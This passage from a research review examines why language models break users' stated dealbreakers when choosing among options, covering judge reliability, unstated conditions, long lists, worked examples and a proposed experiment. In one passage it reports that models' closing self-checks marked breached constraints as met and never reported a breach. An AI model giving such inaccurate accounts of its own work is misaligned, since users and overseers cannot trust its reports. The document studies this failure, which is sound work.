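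The models almost always restated the constraints accurately, but some of their proposals still broke or stretched them. All 1,423 final restatements that the output limit hadn't cut short passed the 80% accuracy threshold. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs with an accurate restatement but an imperfect proposal ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Reminders also test whether forgetting causes violations, since a reminder should prevent forgetting. When Kruthof had the models review the brief after turns 2 and 4, the rate for Qwen3-235B fell from 55.4% to 36.0%. For Llama it fell only to 92.1%, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it stayed at 25.0%. Forgetting therefore accounts for little of the problem in these conversations, although they were short, with the longest filling only 6.3% of a model's context window.

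How often the models really broke a constraint is much less clear. With GPT-5.4 as judge instead of Opus, GPT-5.4's own rate rose from 7.9% to 42.1%, and every other model's rate rose too. Kruthof also wrote software to check 104 of the 234 constraints, mostly numerical limits. The software and a model judge agreed on 96.3% of 2,981 comparisons, which sounds reassuring, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.16. This measure, Cohen's kappa, is

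$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each checker had flagged cases at random at its own rate. The judge flagged 3.9% of the cases and the software 0.5%. Two checkers flagging at those rates at random would agree about 95.6% of the time, simply because both would pass nearly everything. In counts, the judge flagged about 116 cases and the software about 15, with only about ten in common.

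Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the judge also flagged constraints that a proposal had only stretched. When Kruthof counted only outright violations, kappa rose to 0.37, which is still low. The human raters were stricter than the judge. Of the 486 constraints both checked, the raters marked 61 as stretched or violated, including 27 outright violations. The judge marked 26, none of them as outright violations. The judge had also read the models' closing claims of compliance, which the human raters hadn't seen.

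The percentages are poor estimates of a violation rate, but the direction of the effect looks sound. The human raters found at least one outright violation in 2 of 26 proposals written in a single turn and in 15 of 41 written under pressure. Violations should be easier to judge in a test about choosing flats, because the dog is either allowed or not.

Asking the model to check its own work can't replace these probes. Kruthof's judge found 282 departures from a constraint across five commercial models. The models' closing checklists mentioned the constraint in up to 229 of these cases, marked it as met in 223, and never reported a breach.

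### A condition the model can state but doesn't use

If the model restates the dog rule and still picks flat A, the next step is to run the control, which presents the same list without the rule. If the model picks A more often without it, the rule had some effect, but something outweighed it.

CORE-100, a benchmark by Li, Zhang and colleagues, applies this test to unstated conditions. Their project began with a question that spread online in February 2026 about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The user never states that condition, so the model has to infer it. When a user says that a flat must take dogs, the model doesn't have to infer the condition, so these results apply only partly to stated dealbreakers.

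Each of the 100 scenarios has one version in which the condition applies and another in which a small edit removes it, for example by changing the couch to a lamp. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the option that the condition requires 99% of the time when the condition applied and 12% of the time when it didn't. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the ten models, chose it 80% and 39% of the time, and human raters 96% and 10%. None of the models ignored the conditions altogether, and all ten were more likely to apply a condition that had been removed than to miss one that applied.

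Conditions like the car wash, where something has to be at the destination, remained difficult, and GPT-5.4 answered only 47% of those questions correctly. Stating the condition removed most of the errors across the benchmark, raising accuracy to between 95% and 100% for all ten models. That is encouraging for stated dealbreakers, but each question had only two options and usually one tempting feature, so answering it was easier than choosing from a typical list of flats.

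Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested whether two open models internally represent conditions that the prompt doesn't state. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while processing text, to tell prompts where the condition applied from prompts where it didn't. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, but its output correlated only weakly with how strongly each model leaned towards the right answer (0.13 and 0.22, respectively). The paper concludes that the models represent the condition but don't reliably use it when deciding.

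I would be cautious about the first half of that conclusion.

The scenarios came from HOB, an earlier and broader benchmark by largely the same group. Its paired prompts differ by about ten words on average. If the researchers reused those pairs, the probe may have learnt to detect the wording, such as a mention of a gift card, rather than whether the car has to be there.

They also tried activation patching, which meant copying a model's internal state at one layer from a run where the prompt stated the condition into a run where the prompt left it out. This multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, which may only mean that a single layer was the wrong place to intervene.

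A tester without access to a model's internals can ask the model to list the conditions before it answers, which should help if the model can identify them but isn't using them. Li, Krishnan and Padman compared two instructions on ten models. One was to think step by step, as in ordinary chain of thought, and the other was to list the conditions necessary for the goal first. Where the condition applied, step-by-step thinking raised accuracy by 1.2 points and listing raised it by 4.3. Where it didn't apply, accuracy fell by 47.5 points with step-by-step thinking and 42.3 with listing. Taken at face value, these results mean that both instructions made models apply conditions almost regardless of whether they were relevant.

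Those large falls are probably not real. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried both instructions on CORE-100 with four of the same models, but used a simple program to read each choice, where Li, Krishnan and Padman had used a model as judge. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when the condition didn't apply, with gains shown as negative numbers.

| Model | Step by step, model judge | Step by step, program | Listing first, model judge | Listing first, program |
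|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | 0.3 | 44.7 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 | 1.3 | 35.1 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.9 | 1.3 | 53.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | −0.5 | 54.4 | −1.3 |

The most likely explanation is that the judge graded answers incorrectly. In a separate check, Li, Zhang and colleagues told a GPT-5.4 judge which condition a scenario was about, then had it grade answers to the version without that condition. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When they left the condition out of the judge's instructions, its grades matched the program's on all 480 sampled answers. This doesn't prove that the other study's judge made the same mistake, and the studies also used different prompts and answer formats. But Li, Krishnan and Padman also list an impossible accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6 in a related experiment.

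Listing conditions doesn't seem to help much either. An early results page for the project, *Leaderboard, probes, and mitigation*, presented it as a remedy because it raised Llama 4 Scout's overall accuracy on HOB from 70.3% to 79.3%. The later paper separated prompts where the condition applied from those where it was absent, and counted a prompt as correct only if all ten tries were right. Llama's score rose only where the condition was absent, and fell from 66.9% to 57.0% where it applied. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of HOB prompt, but listing gave no reliable gain for any of the four models on CORE-100, whose pairs are more tightly matched. The task in a dealbreaker-first example is easier, because the user has already stated what the model has to check.

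### An attribute that outweighs the condition

The tester can check whether flat A's light outweighed the dog rule by varying the light from poor to superb and keeping everything else the same. A model that screens out flats that break the rule never picks A, while one that weighs the rule against the light picks A more often as the light improves. If a model screens on most tries but misreads the rule on some, its violations should rise at first and then level off at the share of tries on which it misreads the rule.

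Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash across 14 values, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and measured how strongly each of seven open models favoured "walk" over "drive" as its immediate answer. For comparison, they asked the same question about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

A model that screened options by the condition would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Six of the seven models favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their car-wash curves had nearly the same shape as their coffee curves, but sat lower. The condition therefore seems to have counted in favour of driving, but a short enough walk outweighed it. The downward shift also makes it doubtful that the models ignore the condition entirely. GPT-OSS-20B, the model that patching left unchanged,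 showed the same shift, although the mere mention of a car may have caused part of it.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't count this as screening, because the model's curve sloped like the others and it had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. They think it weighs the considerations against each other and happens to reach the right answer. But the slope alone can't prove this, since a model could apply a rule with less confidence when the walk is short.

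In the project's early results, distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal on the answers of six models. The researchers measured this by replacing one phrase at a time with a contradictory one, such as "100m" with "100km" or the car wash with buying a coffee, and comparing how far each change moved the answer. With vaguer replacements, the ratio for the same six models ranged from 1.2 to 19. Changing 100 metres to 100 kilometres is also a much more drastic edit than changing the errand. The revised paper treats the ratio only as a rough sign that distance mattered more, and the ratio can't support a stronger claim.

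The sweeps measured the first word of an answer, before the model had written any reasoning, but the same tendency appeared on HOB, where 14 models, including commercial ones, wrote full answers. In 19 scenarios with three strengths of the same tempting cue, average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one. However, when the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price.

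### What a weighted sum can show

If a tester can predict a model's choices by adding up weighted attributes, it is tempting to conclude that the model weighs. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, made such predictions for four model families, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, which had four attributes rated low, medium or high. Neither option was better on everything. For each model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted

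$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f,$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, $d_f$ is its lead on attribute $f$ in steps (from −2 to 2), and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute.

The fitted weights correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2% for equal weights and 63.4% for counting the attributes on which each option was better. The models' own reports of what had driven their choices were less accurate. The attribute they named as most important had the largest fitted contribution only 61.0% of the time. When Freedman and Toni instead asked the models to score how decisive each attribute was, the match rate was 61.3%.

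Some, but not all, of the mismatches were near ties between two attributes. In 314 cases across three settings where the named and fitted attributes differed, Freedman and Toni removed one or the other from the prompt. Removing the fitted attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named one. A tester who wants to know why a model picked flat A should therefore change the flats' attributes and see whether the choice changes, and put less trust in the model's explanation.

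The tasks had no dealbreakers, so weighing was a reasonable way to choose, and none of this shows that the models weighed where they should have screened. A good fit also can't identify the method, because weighing with a large enough weight on the dog rule produces the same choices as screening.

The fit would also miss some kinds of screening. Suppose a language model rejects any drug with low safety but treats medium and high safety alike. The step from low to medium then decides the choice and the step from medium to high is irrelevant, yet the formula counts both as a one-step lead. Freedman and Toni also tried a more flexible model that doesn't simply add up the attributes, and it predicted 80.6% of choices. But it used the same differences, so it couldn't detect such a cut-off either.

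The car-wash sweeps are better evidence of weighing, because models went against a condition that should have settled the choice once the wrong option was attractive enough. They support the claim that some open models weigh unstated conditions when they answer immediately. Whether models also weigh stated dealbreakers is still an open question. To answer it, a tester would have to state the dog rule plainly, improve the forbidden flat in many small steps, and see whether violations keep rising. None of these studies did that, and none included newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

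### Too many options

On a long list, a model may fail before it weighs or screens the options, because it doesn't compare them properly. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models tasks with exactly one correct answer and increased the number of options from 5 to 160. On 1,000 questions that required finding a relevant passage, Qwen3-30B fell from 99.3% to 91.2%, Llama 3.1 8B from 95.3% to 62.2%, and Phi-4-mini from 88.0% to 28.7%. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

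More options also make a prompt longer, so Lin and colleagues tested length separately by adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. This hardly affected accuracy on the passage task. On the diagnosis task, it lowered the accuracy of three open models by between 2.5 and 6.5 points on average, far less than the extra options did. For example, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on that task fell from 85.0% to 9.0% as the list grew from 5 options to 160.

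The models also increasingly favoured options near the top. With 160 possible diagnoses, the three open models made between 46% and 81% of their picks from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but didn't stop the decline. Splitting the list into small groups and then comparing the winners helped more, as did combining the answers from several shuffled lists. Each method added roughly 20 points to Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at 160 options.

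These tasks show how often long lists lead to wrong answers, but they had no dealbreakers, so they don't show how often long lists lead to violations. A tester who suspects that a long list caused a violation can rerun the request with only flats A and B. If the model now picks B, the length of the list probably contributed. To check whether A's position mattered, the tester can move it from the top of the full list to the bottom.

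A longer list is also more likely to contain an exceptionally attractive forbidden flat, so violations could rise with length even if the model compared every option carefully. The tester can separate the two effects by adding only flats that are less attractive than A.

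## Writing examples that check dealbreakers first

If a model picked flat A because it misread the listing, an example of good choosing won't help much. But if it took the dog rule for a preference, or knew the rule and let good light outweigh it, a solved case in the prompt might help. A complete dealbreaker-first example for the flat request could look like this:

> A user writes, "I have a dog, so the flat has to allow dogs. Ideally it would also have good light, a short commute and a decent kitchen."
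>
> - Flat A: large south-facing windows, 10 minutes from work, new kitchen. "No pets."
> - Flat B: some afternoon sun, 45 minutes from work, small but usable kitchen. "Dogs welcome."
> - Flat C: one window facing a wall, 40 minutes from work, old kitchen with two hotplates. "Dogs and cats allowed."
> - Flat D: bright, 15 minutes from work, fitted kitchen. Pets not mentioned.
>
> The dealbreaker is that the flat has to allow dogs. Good light, a short commute and a decent kitchen are preferences, because they follow "ideally". A fails the dealbreaker ("No pets"), while B ("Dogs welcome") and C ("Dogs and cats allowed") pass. D is unconfirmed because its listing doesn't mention pets. A is therefore out, and so is D unless the landlord confirms that dogs are allowed. That leaves B and C. If no flat remained, the answer would be "none of these". B ranks first because it has better light and a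 better kitchen, and C's commute is only five minutes shorter. The answer is Flat B, with C as the runner-up. D may be worth a phone call.

The reasoning quotes the dealbreaker because a model can change a condition while rephrasing it. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, split product advice into much the same stages and list 19 ways it can fail. They illustrate one with a request for a car with at least six seats. The model notes the requirement correctly, then writes "five" in its list of hard constraints. In their other illustrations, the model changes "SUV or minivan" to "SUV only" and turns a remark about harsh winters into a demand for all-wheel drive. The first change can cause a violation, and the other two can cause false rejections. All three are easy to spot if the user's words appear above the check.

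Each verdict in the examples comes with its evidence, and "unconfirmed" is one of the possible verdicts because product facts are often missing. Hallak and colleagues checked 3,129 car recommendations from seven language models against users' requirements for a drivetrain or transmission. They confirmed that 356 recommendations met the requirement and 34 broke it. They couldn't classify the other 2,739, often because it was unclear which version of a car the language model meant or what that version had. A language model that can only answer "pass" or "fail" must guess in such cases, and a wrong "pass" violates the dealbreaker while appearing to result from a careful check.

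The ranking step uses the preferences the user named. Without it, a model might screen correctly and then choose on some other ground, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when Fan and colleagues asked it to put quality first and it bought the cheaper item. Qin and colleagues used the same two stages when they explained their travel requests to human annotators. A hotel had to pass every item on a checklist, such as "Must allow pets", and the choice among the remaining hotels depended on a separate goal, such as the lowest price.

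### The closest published test

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of examples that check dealbreakers first. *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a benchmark of simulated shoppers. A model plays a customer who has preferences and dealbreakers and chats with a salesperson, played by GPT-5.2, until the customer buys something or leaves. By default, the open models (those whose weights anyone can download) had worked examples in their instructions. The one the paper prints, for smart watches, checks each product "first with dealbreakers then preferences".

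In that example, the shopper would like GPS and can't spend more than $100. The first watch costs $120, so the shopper rejects it. The second costs $90 and has no GPS, but the shopper buys it anyway because GPS was only a preference. The example therefore shows how to avoid both a violation and a false rejection in a few lines. It doesn't include a choice between two watches that both pass, or a case where every watch fails.

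The small open models (4 to 9 billion parameters) still made many wrong decisions with these examples. A decision counted as right if the customer bought an acceptable product the salesperson had recommended, or left when the salesperson had recommended nothing acceptable. GLM-4.6V was right in 51.7% of conversations, Qwen3 in 48.0% and Gemma 3 in 41.7%. GPT-5.6 scored 73.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.3%, but the paper is unclear about whether they had the examples too.

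So a dealbreaker-first example doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to the stated dealbreakers. It's harder to tell whether the example helps at all, because the main results don't include the same open models run without the examples. The score also combines violations with false rejections, and it is affected by faults that have little to do with either. GLM-4.6V made formatting errors in 25.7% of its conversations. Qwen3 left in the first turn in 26.8% of its conversations, and the scoring rule, read literally, counts that as a right decision if the salesperson hasn't yet recommended anything acceptable. Some of Qwen3's 48.0% score may therefore come from leaving before there was anything to decide.

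### Examples with and without reasoning

An example could give only the listings and the right pick, which would make the prompt much shorter. But an experiment on haggling suggests that a model may then copy details of the examples without working out the method behind them. In *交渉LLMにおけるZOPA中間点での合意形成のためのプロンプト・エンジニアリング*, 園田, 宇津呂 and 鈴木 (2026; Sonoda, Utsuro and Suzuki, in Japanese) had two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiate the price of a house. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. People in this situation tend to settle near the middle, at $230,000. Without examples, every deal the two copies reached was at the seller's limit.

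The researchers then put one to five real human negotiations in the prompt, all of which had ended at the midpoint. In some runs they changed the prices in these examples so that the model couldn't reach the right answer by copying a number. In others they also had the model analyse the examples in writing before each of its turns. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended exactly at the midpoint, averaged over the runs with one to five examples.

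| Prices in the examples | Examples only | Examples and written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | 65 | 98 |
| All four times as high | 16 | 75 |
| Two to six times as high, varying by example | 12 | 90 |
| All with the same, much wider range | 3 | 57 |
| A different range and scale in each example | 2 | 83 |

Examples that gave only the answer worked fairly well when their prices matched those in the test, but hardly worked otherwise. This suggests that, in the request for a flat, a model shown only "the answer is B" might learn to pick the second flat or the one with the longest commute.

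The large gains in the last column are weaker evidence for worked examples than they look. The model did not imitate reasoning written inside the examples. It followed a long instruction, which told it to assume that the other side in each example had gained as much as its own side. Suppose a buyer's limit is $A$ and the agreed price is $B$, so that the buyer's gain is $A - B$. If the seller gained the same amount, the whole range between the two limits is $2(A - B)$, and the buyer's share is

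$$\frac{A - B}{2(A - B)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The result is one half regardless of the prices in the example. The instruction then had the model apply that share to the current negotiation, which comes close to telling it to aim for the midpoint. The researchers didn't test a comparable instruction without examples, so their results don't show how much the examples added.

Still, the examples made some difference. With the analysis, examples that varied in price and range led to more midpoint deals than identical ones, by 15 points in one pair of settings and 26 in the other. 園田 and colleagues suggest that varied numbers discourage the model from copying any one of them. In the hardest setting, success rose from 50% with one example to 100% with five, but each figure comes from only 20 negotiations.

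### Reminders, separate steps and order

A model that imitates a dealbreaker-first example repeats the dealbreaker shortly before choosing, writes out a verdict for each option, and leaves the preferences until last. Any of these might reduce violations. If the repetition accounted for the whole reduction, a one-line reminder would work as well as a page of examples and use far fewer tokens.

Little evidence suggests that repetition alone helps much. Hallak and colleagues started Llama 70B's answers to 400 car requests with a list of facts copied from the user's request. The share of recommendations that matched a car named in online replies to the same request was 22.9% without the list and 22.0% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the people who replied may have recommended unsuitable cars themselves, so a list could easily prevent a few violations without changing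 how often the model agreed with them. The model could also rewrite the list before using it. Kruthof tested the question more directly with reminders that asked models to review a research brief. These clearly reduced violations for one model but hardly reduced them for others.

The evidence for working in separate steps is better, though it is old and comes from a different task. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024), in *Multi-Conditional Ranking with Large Language Models*, asked models to rank three, five or seven items under one, two or three conditions, each with a priority. For example, a user might want films sorted by length (low priority) and by rating (medium priority), with the highest-rated film moved to the end because they have already seen it (high priority). Their method, EXSIR, uses separate calls to the same model to extract the conditions from the request, sort them by priority,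 and then apply them to the list one at a time.

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved the most. The percentage of lists of five short items that it ordered perfectly, shown in the table, rose by 14.4 percentage points.

| Number of conditions | One request | Separate steps (EXSIR) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 71.4 | 72.1 |
| Two | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| Three | 14.4 | 28.8 |

The method made almost no difference with one condition but doubled the score with three. This is consistent with models being able to apply each condition but having trouble handling several together. Models also met the high-priority condition more often. With three short items, the rate rose from 34.0% to 51.6% for o1-mini, from 39.4% to 50.7% for GPT-4 and from 37.0% to 51.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. The high-priority condition is the closest one to a dealbreaker, although it only puts an item first or last and never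 removes it.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested whether separate calls were necessary by describing the steps in a single prompt. GPT-4 did worse with this prompt than with EXSIR, and on paragraph-long items it did worse than with no description of the steps at all. They call this chain of thought, but their prompt told the model to report only the final list and not explain anything, so GPT-4 had nowhere to write the steps down. The comparison shows that GPT-4 did better working through the conditions in writing over several calls than silently in one. It doesn't show whether one call with written reasoning, which is what a dealbreaker-first example produces, would have done as well.

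In the paper's tests, worked examples with reasoning helped only marginally, and only when they closely matched the new case, with the same number and category of conditions and a similar number and type of items. The paper gives no figures for this, and the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. Current models may generalise better from a few examples, but a tester should check this before relying on it.

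EXSIR applies the conditions from lowest priority to highest, the reverse of a dealbreaker-first example. Each step reorders the list, so the last condition applied takes precedence. If the model moved the film the user has seen to the end and then sorted everything by rating, the sort would undo the move. Screening avoids this problem because later steps can't restore a flat that has been removed from the list.

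A program that makes no mistakes would choose flat B whether it ruled out A and D before or after ranking the flats on light, commute and kitchen. The order can matter for a language model, because if it ranks first, its output already contains an argument for A when it reaches the dog rule. This is a plausible reason to check dealbreakers first, but none of the experiments above tests it.

The order can't help much if the dealbreaker itself is hard to check. *WorldTravel* (2026) had GPT-5.2 plan trips whose hard constraints were about time, so the whole schedule had to be feasible. In one version, the instructions told the model to ignore prices and the choice of hotel and consider only the schedule. That goes further than putting preferences second, yet the share of feasible plans rose only from 32.67% to 33.33%, or one more plan out of 150. When the model had to read some of the information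 from images, the share rose from 19.33% to 21.33%, or three more plans. GPT-5.2 failed because it couldn't work out the timing, and soft preferences had little to do with it. "No pets" is much easier to check than a timetable, so order might matter more for the flat.

### Choosing the examples

One example can't cover all the mistakes a model might make, so four is a reasonable start. The examples below use domains other than flats, so that a tester can tell whether the model has learned the procedure or only something about flats.

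| Request | Options | Right answer | Mistake it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel with step-free access, ideally with a pool | The hotel with the best pool has steps at the door, and a plain one is step-free | The plain hotel | Violation |
| A laptop under $900, with long battery life most important after that | Three cost less than $900 | The one with the longest battery life | Preference error |
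| A restaurant with no nuts in the kitchen | All of them use nuts, and one has superb reviews | None | Violation when nothing passes |
| A train that arrives before noon; "I'd really, really love a window seat" | One train arrives in time and has only aisle seats left | That train | False rejection |

The set includes the restaurant example because models playing customers have trouble leaving without buying something. In a conversation that Pruksachatkun and colleagues list among Gemma's failures, the customer wanted a rugged hiking watch with GPS. The salesperson found nothing suitable in the catalogue and suggested looking elsewhere. The customer asked for the closest option and bought a watch with no built-in GPS and no stated protection against rough use. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found a related failure.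 When particular people lost interest in reality, the simulations couldn't reproduce their decline in interest.

If every example ends in a purchase, a model may infer that it always has to choose something. Too many examples that end in "none" could have the opposite effect, so one in four seems a sensible starting point.

The train example covers the opposite mistake, treating a wish as a dealbreaker. "I'd really, really love" is stronger language than "under $900", but it still describes a wish. A model that goes by the strength of the wording might turn down the only train that arrives in time. If the examples showed only strict screening and never a strong wish going unmet, the model might start to treat every condition as a dealbreaker. This risk matters more now than it did in 2025, because most of GPT-6 Astra's errors in the October 2026 results came on tasks where it should have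 acted.

The evidence is mixed on whether the examples should come from the user's own domain. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's result favours examples that closely match the new request, while the haggling results favour variety. These findings can both hold if the examples need to match the request in structure but vary in their details. For a service that only recommends flats, the developer could write four flat examples with the same steps but different dealbreakers, rents and numbers of options. One might include a near miss, such as a lovely flat just over the rent limit. The right answer should also appear in a different position each time, or the model might learn the position.

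A developer can then find out which examples are worth keeping by leaving them out one at a time. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBrew*, do this for "skills", which are short pieces of written advice that an AI agent looks up while it works. They rerun a task without one of the skills and see how much the agent's score changes, then average the change over all the tasks that used that skill. For a set of examples, let $v$ be the violation rate with the full set and $v_{-i}$ the rate without example $i$. The contribution of that example is

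$$c_i = v_{-i} - v.$$

If violations rise from 4% to 7% when the developer removes the restaurant example, that example contributes 3 percentage points. The developer has to do the same calculation for false rejections, since the example might also cause some of those. This method can undervalue overlapping examples. If two demonstrate the same thing, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would.

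Hu and colleagues also use one set of tasks to propose changes to the advice and a separate set to decide whether to accept them. Similarly, a developer who rewrites the examples until the model gets 50 particular requests right has probably fitted the examples to those requests, and needs new requests to measure the result.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

The following is a design for an experiment and reports no results. It gives the same requests to the same model with four different prompts:

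1. An instruction only, such as "Check every option against the user's dealbreakers, remove those that fail, then rank the rest on the preferences. If none remain, say so."
2. Four examples with the right answer and no reasoning.
3. The same four examples, with reasoning that weighs the options.
4. The same four examples, with reasoning that checks the dealbreakers first.

Only the first prompt includes the instruction to screen options. If the third prompt included it too, the instruction would conflict with that prompt's examples, which show how to weigh options.

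The third prompt takes the most care to write. Its examples need the same options and the same right answers as the fourth, because an example that ended with flat A would encourage violations through its answer, whatever its reasoning. They should also be about as long and mention the dealbreaker about as often. For the flat request, the weighing version could go like this:

> The dog matters more to this user than light, commute or kitchen. A has the best light, commute and kitchen, but it doesn't allow dogs ("No pets"), which counts heavily against it. B allows dogs ("Dogs welcome") and has some sun and a usable kitchen, but the commute is long. C also allows dogs ("Dogs and cats allowed") and is five minutes closer to work than B, but it is darker and has a worse kitchen. D is bright and close to work, but the listing doesn't mention pets, which is a serious drawback. B has the best balance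 of advantages and drawbacks, followed by C.

This reaches the right answer because it gives the dog rule enough weight. A model that imitates it on a new request has to set its own weights, and may give a dealbreaker too little. A developer might well write such an example without noticing the problem. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, used a similar template to have models choose between bundles of university courses for a student. The model recalls the courses in each bundle, lists the preferences they match, considers which courses complement or duplicate each other, and then decides. They found that this led to fewer mistakes than asking for a choice directly. Weighing suits that task because most of what a student says about courses is a matter of degree. Their result also suggests that almost any kind of reasoning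 might beat answers alone, so the comparison needs the third prompt.

Each difference between two prompts would answer a separate question.

| If violations are lower with | than with | then |
|---|---|---|
| Dealbreaker-first examples | Instruction only | Showing the procedure works better than describing it |
| Weighing examples | Answers only | Written reasoning helps, even when it doesn't screen |
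| Dealbreaker-first examples | Weighing examples | Screening helps beyond the effect of reasoning and length |
| Answers only | Instruction only | Right answers alone do more than a description of the steps |

The third row matters most. If a tester compared dealbreaker-first examples only with a bare request, the examples could look effective just because they made the model write more before it answered. If the weighing examples did as well as the dealbreaker-first ones, the tester would learn that thinking about the options in writing helps the model and that the screening steps add nothing.

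Two more prompts would separate the remaining explanations. One is a reminder that only repeats the user's dealbreaker after the listings. If it reduced violations as much as the dealbreaker-first examples did, a developer could use one sentence instead of the examples. The other prompt reverses the steps in the fourth prompt's examples, ranking all the flats first and then removing those that break the dealbreaker. This would help explain any gain over the weighing examples, which differ from the dealbreaker-first examples both in when the dog rule comes up and in whether breaking it removes a flat. If the reversed examples worked as well as the dealbreaker-first ones, the gain would come from removing flats. If they did no better than weighing, the gain would depend on checking the dealbreaker before the model writes favourably about flat A.

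The requests have to be hard enough that the model sometimes violates a dealbreaker. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in all 60 runs on one set of shopping tasks, so examples couldn't improve its results there. Screenshots, long lists or a weaker model would leave more room for a difference. Reasoning models usually reason at length even when the examples contain only answers, as in the second prompt, so the differences in the table will probably be smaller for them than for a model that answers at once.

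It takes more than 600 independent trials per prompt to detect a fall from 9% to 5% reliably, so the four main prompts need at least 2,400 answers. The tester should also write several sets of examples, because a different four might do better or worse than the hotel, laptop, restaurant and train. With five sets, the tester can see whether the dealbreaker-first version beats the weighing version in each.

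A tester can also check whether the model followed the pattern by having a program look for a verdict on every option before the first mention of a preference. If the model still picks flat A after marking it as a failure, the examples changed its writing but not its choice. If it never wrote the verdicts, it didn't imitate the examples, and the tester could try clearer or more closely matched ones before concluding that screening doesn't help.

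## When reasoning or examples make compliance worse

A dealbreaker-first example makes a model write more before it answers and gives it earlier decisions to copy. Both can make compliance worse, because the model can fail to apply a simple rule when it writes more reasoning, or infer the wrong rule from the example. It can also rule out flat A in writing and then recommend it.

### Reasoning that crowds out a simple rule

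The main evidence that reasoning can hurt compliance comes from *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on two benchmarks, with and without an instruction to think step by step before answering. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that are more elaborate, and some of their constraints depend on others. The score on both is the share of constraints that the answer satisfies.

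On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse when they reasoned first, and on ComplexBench all of them did. The average IFEval score across 13 models fell from 63.8% to 58.2%. Llama 3 8B lost 16 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than one. These figures come from the first version of a paper later published at NeurIPS 2025. The published version covers more than 20 models and reports the same pattern.

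Li, Yu and colleagues also read the answers that reasoning had changed. Reasoning often helped with layouts and exact wording. It hurt when the model planned the content but neglected a mechanical rule, or when it added something helpful that broke one. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to repeat a request and then write a hotel advertisement, all without commas. It noted the ban in its reasoning, but then repeated a sentence of the request that it had left out when answering without reasoning, and that sentence contained a comma.

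To explain the drops, they measured attention. Each time a language model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights determine how much each token influences the next one. GPT-4o marked the words in each prompt that stated a constraint. Let $C$ be those tokens, $\mathcal{A}$ the tokens of the answer, and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ the average weight that layer $l$ of the model gives to token $j$ while producing token $t$. The constraint attention of that layer is

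$$\bar\beta^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}.$$

Attention to the constraints was usually lower when the model wrote its answer after reasoning than when it answered directly. The drop was larger, on average, where reasoning had made the answer worse than where it had made it better.

Part of that fall is arithmetic, because the attention weights at each step sum to 1. If 100 tokens precede the answer and the model spreads its attention evenly, each token gets a hundredth. Adding 300 tokens of reasoning reduces each share to a four-hundredth, even though attention is still spread evenly. The reasoning may also restate the ban on commas, and the measure doesn't count attention to the restatement. The difference between good and bad outcomes is better evidence, but it is only a correlation, and the layer-by-layer comparison used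 a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

The first of their four remedies was in-context examples. They took typical failures, corrected the reasoning and the answer by hand until the answer met every constraint, and put four of these corrected examples before each IFEval prompt. The table lists scores in percent for some of the models.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and four examples |
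|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 |
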